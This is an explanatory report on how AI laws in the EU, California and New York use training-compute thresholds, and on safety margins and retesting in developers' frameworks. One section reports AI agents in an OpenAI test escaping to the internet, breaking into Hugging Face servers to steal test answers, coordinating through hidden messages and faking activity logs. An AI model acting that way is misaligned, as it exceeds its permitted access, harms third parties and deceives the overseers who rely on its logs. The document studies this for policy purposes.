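GPT-5.5 came out after OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall quickly, so a better base model may have helped it improve on the models just before it. But its loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's, and when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises. Pretraining loss alone therefore can't explain GPT-5.5's capabilities, and most of the difference from GPT-4.5 probably comes from post-training and from how well the model uses long attempts.

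Anthropic has the data that could settle the matter for its own models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team saw internal figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The answer would change what forecasters should watch. If the jump came from a larger base model, the next one is likely to follow the next very large pre-training run, which takes months and leaves some trace in purchases of chips and power. If it came from reinforcement learning, another could arrive in a new checkpoint of a model evaluators have already tested.

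## How laws count training compute and which models they miss

Laws in the European Union and California define which AI models they cover mainly by training compute, so a model can become much more capable without its developer taking on new legal duties. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and California set its own at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Both laws count post-training as well as pre-training. But a model that owes its abilities to reinforcement learning can still stay below the threshold, because that training may add little to the total.

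### The EU's threshold

Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document it, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company must then also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine companies that neglect them.

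A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that a planned run will pass it. The company can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model, but the developer has no duty to report it, so the Commission may not learn of the model until someone else has noticed what it can do.

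One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, sets out what to count. The rule covers all activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Synthetic data are training examples written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Reinforcement learning isn't among the examples but clearly fits the description. The rule is broader than the 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which left out synthetic data, as Epoch AI notes.

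### California, New York and Illinois

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. The wording of the two laws compares as follows:

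| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, under the general description | Counts, by name |
| Synthetic data | Generating them counts | Not named |
| A teacher model | Generating its answers counts; its own training is not named | Not named |
| Who has the main duties | Any company that puts the model on the EU market | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |

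SB 53 applies to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. All must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state their assessments of the risks from internal model use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and predicts that the law will apply to only a handful of companies. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according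 to the National Law Review.

*California SB 53* (2025) was originally broader. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In the bill's opening findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

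The threshold is also hard to change. A state agency must recommend any updates to the law's main definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that this is workable in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year. It considers the same process a serious flaw in any federal copy, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree that it should. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

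New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As in SB 53, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Under the version that legislators passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on compute for the distillation, however few operations its training took. The amendments replaced most of the original text with wording like California's and may have removed this clause.

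Illinois has enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces the New York and Illinois laws to California's SB 53. To the extent that Illinois copied California's definition of a frontier model, its law has the same gaps.

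### Equal weight for unequal compute

The EU and California both count training operations regardless of how much they improve the model. o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet o1-high scored 29 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Suppose a developer has pre-trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 10% for either reasoning training or more pre-training. The legal total is 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP either way, below California's threshold, though reasoning training might make the model much more capable while more pre-training would barely change it.

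Lawmakers could lower the threshold from time to time if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, as Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind point out. This works less well when developers divide their compute differently. A threshold low enough to catch a modest base model with excellent reasoning training would also catch weaker models that used the same amount of compute almost entirely for pre-training.

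Epoch AI expected this problem to grow with post-training's share of total compute. If each operation of reinforcement learning keeps adding much more capability than an operation of pre-training, the total will become steadily less informative. But the early gains took unusually little compute, and further gains take much more, which the total does include. The total is therefore most misleading for a model with a small amount of very effective post-training. For a model like Grok 4, which used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, it at least reflects most of the training effort.

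### Compute that stays out of the total

Weighting wouldn't help with computation that isn't counted at all. The largest omission is probably distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". In its classic form, the teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token in a text, and the student trains to match those probabilities. The student gets more information per token than in ordinary pre-training, where it sees only the token that came next. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta later used Llama 4 Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models.

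Making such a student takes compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce the probabilities or answers, and to train the student. In an invented example, a teacher with 500 billion active parameters takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It then writes 2 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a student with 50 billion parameters trains on them, which takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. California's definition, read literally, counts only the student's training. The EU's wording also counts generating the tokens, but the total is only 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold. If the teacher's training counted as well, the student would be above both thresholds.

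Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward its students would also cause problems. A single teacher may train dozens of students, some of them tiny, and each would inherit the teacher's total. A developer that trains on another company's model also can't know how much compute that model took. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Neither company alone could calculate the total for a resulting model, because MiniMax doesn't know how much compute Claude's training took and Anthropic doesn't know how MiniMax used the exchanges.

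Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over a threshold even when the teacher model is not much larger. Generating this data accounted for about 25% of the pre-training compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 2.5 × 10²⁵ to generate training data, counting both gives 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the model over a 10²⁶ threshold that training alone would not reach. Developers also use models to filter text, expand a bare mathematics problem into worked steps or, as with the Chinese model Kimi K2, build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It is hard to decide how much of this counts as "data generation".

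The reward models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning raise a similar problem. A developer may have to generate and rate millions of answers to train a good one. According to Epoch AI, current rules leave out this compute entirely, although the EU recital is broad enough that a regulator could reasonably include at least part of it.

Most of a company's research compute goes into work that never becomes part of a released model. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' spending went to the final training runs of released models.

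| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to small-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably accounted for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending. The estimates are also rough, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

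Leaving out the compute used for experiments is easier to defend than leaving out a teacher model's, because a failed experiment doesn't make the final model more capable. But a successful one can save a great deal of compute in every later run, and other companies can copy the method without repeating the search. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fitted this prediction and Z.ai didn't, and data from three companies is too limited to settle it. If the prediction is right, once one company has built a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a vast research programme, others will build successors below the threshold without such a programme.

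### Tools, longer attempts and other companies' changes

The EU's count stops at deployment, and California's includes only training. Neither count changes when a user gives a finished model better software or more time to work. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much more capable programmer by giving it access to files, databases and other tools. OpenAI's o3 also scored substantially higher with tools than without.

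The laws partly account for such gains. A company with a model above the EU threshold has to keep assessing its risks after release, and those assessments should cover the tools that people use with it. Companies don't have to do this for models below the threshold. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained the most from a larger token budget, so this omission becomes more serious if developers keep making newer models with less training compute.

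Another company may also retrain the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out when a business that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. As a rule of thumb, it does so if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

A business that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model can use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A business that exceeds the threshold takes on the full set of duties for systemic-risk models if the original is one. Otherwise, its duties cover only what it changed. The threshold is meant to spare the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, while the original developer remains responsible for the model it released.

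Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra shows how much a company can change a model while staying below that limit. Nvidia built this strong reasoning model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train. The limit for modifying that model is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Nvidia's reinforcement learning took about 10²³, less than a hundredth of the limit. Even a company that repeated DeepSeek's R1 training on someone else's base model would stay below the limit, because that training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The gpt-oss experiments suggest that removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, and doing so can expose dangerous knowledge that the original developer tried to keep out of reach.

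California's threshold is even harder for a modifier to reach, since the company must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations. An earlier bill from the California Legislature, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, included models made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would probably have missed Llama-Nemotron Ultra too. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000. Reinforcement learning would have to use chips more than a hundred times less efficiently for that much compute to cost $10 million.

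### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how many leading models fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some were considerably below the threshold. McCandlish thought people generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic needed.

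Under SB 53, a model below 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model, so its developer doesn't have to publish a report on it or tell the state about its incidents. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but another company with an equally efficient method could legally release a comparable model without publishing one. Many of these Claude models may still exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is one-tenth of SB 53's.

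McCandlish didn't name the models or give a figure for any of them. His word "most" also allows for exceptions, which could be the most capable models. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too, but that several earlier Opus models didn't. If so, the threshold still covered the strongest Claude models and missed the next tier down.

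It is also unclear exactly what Anthropic counted. The commenter backslashN reports a later clarification that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning, but it is still unclear whether they include compute used for synthetic data, reward models and teacher models. backslashN also speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. This is unconfirmed, but if true, part of the compute behind Opus 4.8 would appear only in the total for Mythos.

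The disclosure shows how unreliable outside estimates can be. The commenter had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is at least three times too high if those models are among the ones McCandlish meant. One reason was an assumption about number formats. Chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of a run, but not the number format, can be wrong by a factor of two. Neither California's threshold nor the EU's distinguishes between formats. A regulator trying to find undeclared models from records of chip use would face the same uncertainty.

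McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which include more efficient pre-training as well as post-training. The loss curve that Kaplan published on the same day supports this wider reading, because Anthropic's base models were improving too. McCandlish's statement is therefore strong evidence that counting training compute misses capable models, but not that post-training is the main reason.

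Anthropic has an interest in how people read this statement, because it implies that the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't have their figures. On the other hand, he accepted that disclosing the information had a competitive downside, and Anthropic has supported a lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June, which he expected to affect the company more than most. He also argued that, besides the size of a single run, regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

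### The Hugging Face attack and California's review

At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that an attack by AI agents that summer "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the agents had exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, then broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, about 1,200 agents found a place where others had left secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

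McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. He may not know whether that was the reason, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute used to train the models involved. The threshold also can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly for models of any size. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack. The faked logs come closest to meeting the definition, but the agents faked them during a test.

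Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore probably not have forced OpenAI to report the attack. Mission Local adds that SB 53 didn't cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the OpenAI attack. But SB 1047 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. If OpenAI's models were below that compute threshold, as McCandlish's explanation implies, SB 1047 would probably have missed them too.

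Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety rules in September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. It also refers to a law, signed that month, under which the state will certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks.

The state published the results on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a report by the Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and experts including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The report recommends compulsory safety standards, independent oversight, procedures for shutting models down, and disclosure of how far companies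 have automated their AI research. Its recommendations would also let the state cap the most dangerous forms of that research.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) adds that the recommendations include wider incident reporting, which could cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and baseline standards for all AI developers. Taken literally, the second recommendation would remove the 10²⁶ threshold for those standards, though a legislature would have to decide whether a university laboratory or a five-person company should have the same duties as OpenAI. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after he takes office in January 2027.

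Until then, the state will learn mainly about the incidents that SB 53 already defines. From January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A low number of incidents in the first summary would be weak evidence of safety, since the best-known incident of 2026 wouldn't be included.

### The case for keeping a first filter

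Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these failures, because they meant compute only as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for the state before SB 53, took roughly this position in 2025. It considered training compute the most attractive threshold at the time among those based on what goes into developing a model, but best used with other measures.

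Despite their criticisms, Epoch AI and its co-authors expected the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing mostly among the models with the most compute. This expectation is reasonable because the companies with the largest budgets can also use better algorithms and post-training, and can apply them to larger base models, which tend to gain more from the same reinforcement learning. A small developer may match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, but this year's best model will probably come from a developer that used the same methods on a larger scale.

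The commenter on the McCandlish disclosure made a rough calculation. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods developed since then cut the requirement to a third, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Both starting figures are guesses, but the calculation shows that a threshold can stop covering many models below the frontier while still covering those at the frontier.

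A model can be dangerous even when it is well behind the frontier, though. If it can give real help with a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after much better models exist, and so does any later model with the same ability. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that first appears at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP will fall below California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after a little over three. A fixed threshold would then give early warning of a new danger but gradually stop covering later models that pose the same danger.

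McCandlish's disclosure is harder for defenders of compute thresholds to answer, because some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier when Anthropic released them. This is a stronger objection to California's threshold than to thresholds in general, since one ten times lower might have caught those models. A threshold can also help officials learn about models below it. A developer with one model above the threshold has to set up a safety framework and a channel to the state, and officials can ask about its other models even where the law doesn't require answers. They have no such contact with a company whose models all stay below the threshold.

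## Setting safety margins and deciding when to retest

A developer that tests a model in January and releases it with light safeguards relies on that result until it tests again. Before then, its staff may train the model further, users will find better prompts and tools, and someone may steal the parameters. The developer therefore has to judge from the January score what the model will be able to do months later. Laws based on training compute leave most of that judgement to the developer.

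### Starting protections below the dangerous score

Davidson and colleagues recommended treating every measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. The developer decides which score would be dangerous, then starts protections, such as restricting who can use the model, at a lower score. The difference between the two scores is the safety margin. If later enhancements add less than the margin, the model stays below the dangerous level even without retesting.

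A developer can also build a safety margin into how it scores tests. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and considered a danger threshold met once the model passed half of the tasks. METR's time-horizon curve gives a rough estimate of the margin gained by lowering the pass mark from 50% to 10%. If success falls gradually as tasks get longer (k = 1 in METR's formula), a model succeeds 10% of the time on tasks nine times as long as those it completes half the time, which is a ninefold margin in task length. If success falls more steeply (k = 2), the margin is only threefold.

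### Calculating the margin

A margin has to cover any ability the testers failed to bring out, improvements the developer makes before the next test, and whatever outsiders could add after a release or theft. If we express each as a multiple of the time horizon, protections should start at

D / (E × G × O)

where D is the horizon judged dangerous, E the elicitation gap today, G the growth expected before the next test and O the outsiders' contribution. Multiplying them assumes that they are separate. If outsiders and the developer would discover the same improvements, the formula counts those twice and the margin is wider than it needs to be.

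Growth is the easiest of the three to estimate if the ability follows a trend. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between six-monthly tests. Suppose a developer considers a 40-hour horizon (an invented figure) on hacking tasks dangerous. The table shows the horizon at which protections would have to start to allow for growth alone, at the latest doubling time and at METR's original one of about seven months.

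| Time between tests | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Protections start at | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Protections start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours | 1.1 times | 36 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 1.3 times | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 13 hours | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4 hours | 3.3 times | 12 hours |

A model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in about two months at the faster rate. A developer that tests monthly could still wait to add protections, but one that tests every three or six months should already have them.

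Testing more often reduces only the allowance for growth. Suppose better elicitation would double the measured horizon and outsiders could then increase it by another 50%, so that E is 2 and O is 1.5. With tests every six months, the full margin is 9.5 and protections start at about 4 hours. With monthly tests, the margin is still 3.6 and protections start at 11 hours. An elicitation gap of 2 may be too small for hacking, since a larger token budget alone raised the best models' horizon sevenfold in AISI's tests. A developer with a gap that large would gain more from improving its tests than from running them more often.

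Running tests and preparing safeguards also take time, and the model may keep improving in the meantime. If two months pass between the start of a test and the safeguards taking effect, G rises from 3.2 to 4.7 with tests every six months and from 1.2 to 1.8 with monthly tests. A developer can shorten this delay by building the safeguards before it needs them.

METR's trend probably overstates how fast any single model improves, because it follows the best new model at each date. A developer that tests every new model before using it needs to allow only for improvements to models it has already tested. For open models, about half of recent progress came at a fixed pretraining loss. If the same share applied to time horizons, a given base model's horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in six months instead of 3.2. But a margin calculated from a trend doesn't allow for jumps like the one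 in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview.

### SaferAI's forecast of future enhancements

To estimate what outsiders might add, a developer needs to know how quickly enhancements improve. Davidson and colleagues left this to future research. They suggested tracking how the compute-equivalent gain of the best enhancements rises over time and finding out whether total improvement has a ceiling.

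Eli and Joel attempted such a forecast for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They extended the 2023 survey to estimate a trend in the compute-equivalent gain. They reasoned that a model's abilities will keep growing after its release or theft as people build on it, so a risk assessment has to include that growth. They estimated very rough rates of improvement, warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the available data were insufficient without new experiments.

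One weakness Eli and Joel identified is that nobody knows how well enhancements combine, so a forecaster can't simply multiply each year's gains together. They also wanted to replace the compute-equivalent gain, and the idea of an average task, with direct tests of dangerous abilities.

A developer could collect some of this evidence itself by keeping an old model unchanged and retesting it each year with the newest prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. The rise in its score would show how much outsiders could have improved it on the tasks that matter. The developer would still have to assume that next year's methods will help about as much as last year's did.

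### What should trigger a new test

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that adjusts training compute for better methods. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer, wider than the fourfold interval, so that training could continue while the tests ran.

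When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to demonstrate a sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts, and one round of testing finished three days late.

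Anthropic responded in October 2024 by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so that its teams wouldn't have to rush elicitation. This was reasonable at the time, since poor elicitation can easily require a larger increase in the safety margin than a longer interval does. With the horizon doubling every seven months, the change raised the growth allowance from 1.3 to 1.8. At the 2026 rate, the same change would raise it from 1.8 to 3.2, which makes the longer interval much harder to justify.

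A compute rule has the advantage that tests automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy illustrates normal progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency. If that takes a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold a year, a fourfold rise takes 3.8 months, so the tests would come twice as often.

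The compute rule fails when gains come from post-training. A developer that measured effective compute by pretraining loss would have seen no reason to test o1 after GPT-4o, since their losses were practically equal. It could instead convert the gain from reasoning training into an equivalent increase in compute, but Epoch AI's estimates of that increase for Claude 3.7 ranged from 1 to 100 times. The low estimate would require no new test, while the high one exceeds three of the rule's fourfold steps.

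Testing on fixed dates catches gradual gains that nobody noticed, such as those from better prompts, but can miss a jump the week after a test. Testing after each major change in post-training would catch that jump, but it is hard to decide which changes are major because a long reinforcement learning run produces many checkpoints. A developer can run a quick automatic test on every checkpoint and a full one when the score rises by more than a set amount. A developer can also use a forecast to set the date, and test early when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next scheduled round.

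Google DeepMind has used several of these rules. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the February 2025 version, it replaced those figures with regular testing and "alert thresholds", scores that indicate a model may reach a critical level before the next round. These thresholds are close to the margin calculated above, since they account for the interval between tests, but Google DeepMind didn't set a general size for the margin.

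OpenAI also moved away from using compute to decide when to retest. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include agents used only within OpenAI, and distilled models or small updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also lists allowing users to fine-tune a model and releasing its parameters, both of which let outsiders add more capability even if the model itself hasn't changed.

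Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

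A post-training run that makes a model much more capable would therefore require a new analysis, however little compute it used. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and it has to test a model to find out whether it meets that standard. The company also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the policy contains nothing as definite as a sixfold buffer. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was similarly vague, allowing release under ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

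A safety margin gives a developer time to prepare, but that time is only useful if the developer will stop when it isn't ready. Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a threshold is crossed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

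### Forecasting and elicitation under the EU code

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that companies can show compliance with the AI Act's duties on systemic risk by signing its Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed in 2025. The code's safety chapter, published that July, covers each part of the margin:

- **Forecasts.** A company estimates when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.
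- **Elicitation.** Testers use methods at least as good as the state of the art and match what realistic attackers could do, for example by adjusting inference compute, scaffolding and fine-tuning.
- **Margins.** The company's risk tiers include an appropriate margin for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people get around.
- **Retesting.** Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it defines in advance, such as a date, an amount of training or inference compute, or the addition of new tools. For its most capable models, it generally updates its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

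The code is more useful than a compute threshold for catching gains from post-training, because several of its duties apply to improvements that need no new pre-training. But it doesn't say how large an "appropriate" margin is, and an honest forecast can give too wide a range of dates to determine one. In the earlier example, a model with a 10-hour horizon is two doublings away from the dangerous level. It would reach that level in about 7 months at the current rate and 14 months at the older one. A company that preferred the later date could cite a real trend to support it.

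### Anthropic's forecast as a trigger

Under Anthropic's policy, a forecast can already be enough to cross one threshold, the point at which AI dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. That rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

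On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that also credits a bot, Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research.

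It was sensible to act on the expected trend rather than wait for clearer measurements, because the measurements came late and were close to the threshold. In its original filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

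Outsiders can't easily check such a forecast, though. The filing omits the names of the future models and the size and timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects, and the company's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts of future models' results. The same discretion would let a less cautious developer forecast slow progress and avoid its own threshold. Companies could reduce this problem by giving dated forecasts to an independent evaluator, who would publish them later alongside the results. A record of past errors would also help developers decide how wide to make future margins.

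Anthropic's plans for this level include keeping detailed logs of its AI development, using AI to search them for threats, and systematically testing its models for misaligned behaviour. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering a model that crosses the threshold. It's unclear whether this requirement applies when the company has met the threshold through expected progress but says its newest model hasn't crossed it.

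Further measures followed on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, adds that the company is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive presents the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards legislation he proposes, so they aren't necessarily a response to the threshold.

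Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits would total only 84 days. At the current doubling time, the horizon grows by about 9% in 14 days. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, during which the horizon would grow by roughly 50% to 75%. A wait mainly allows time for testing, and METR's team needed 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's data on research acceleration. Two weeks may be enough to run standard tests, but probably not to find out how much capability better elicitation would add.

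### How the companies' frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. They also want companies to keep checking their safeguards, since better scaffolding can make them inadequate even if the model doesn't change.

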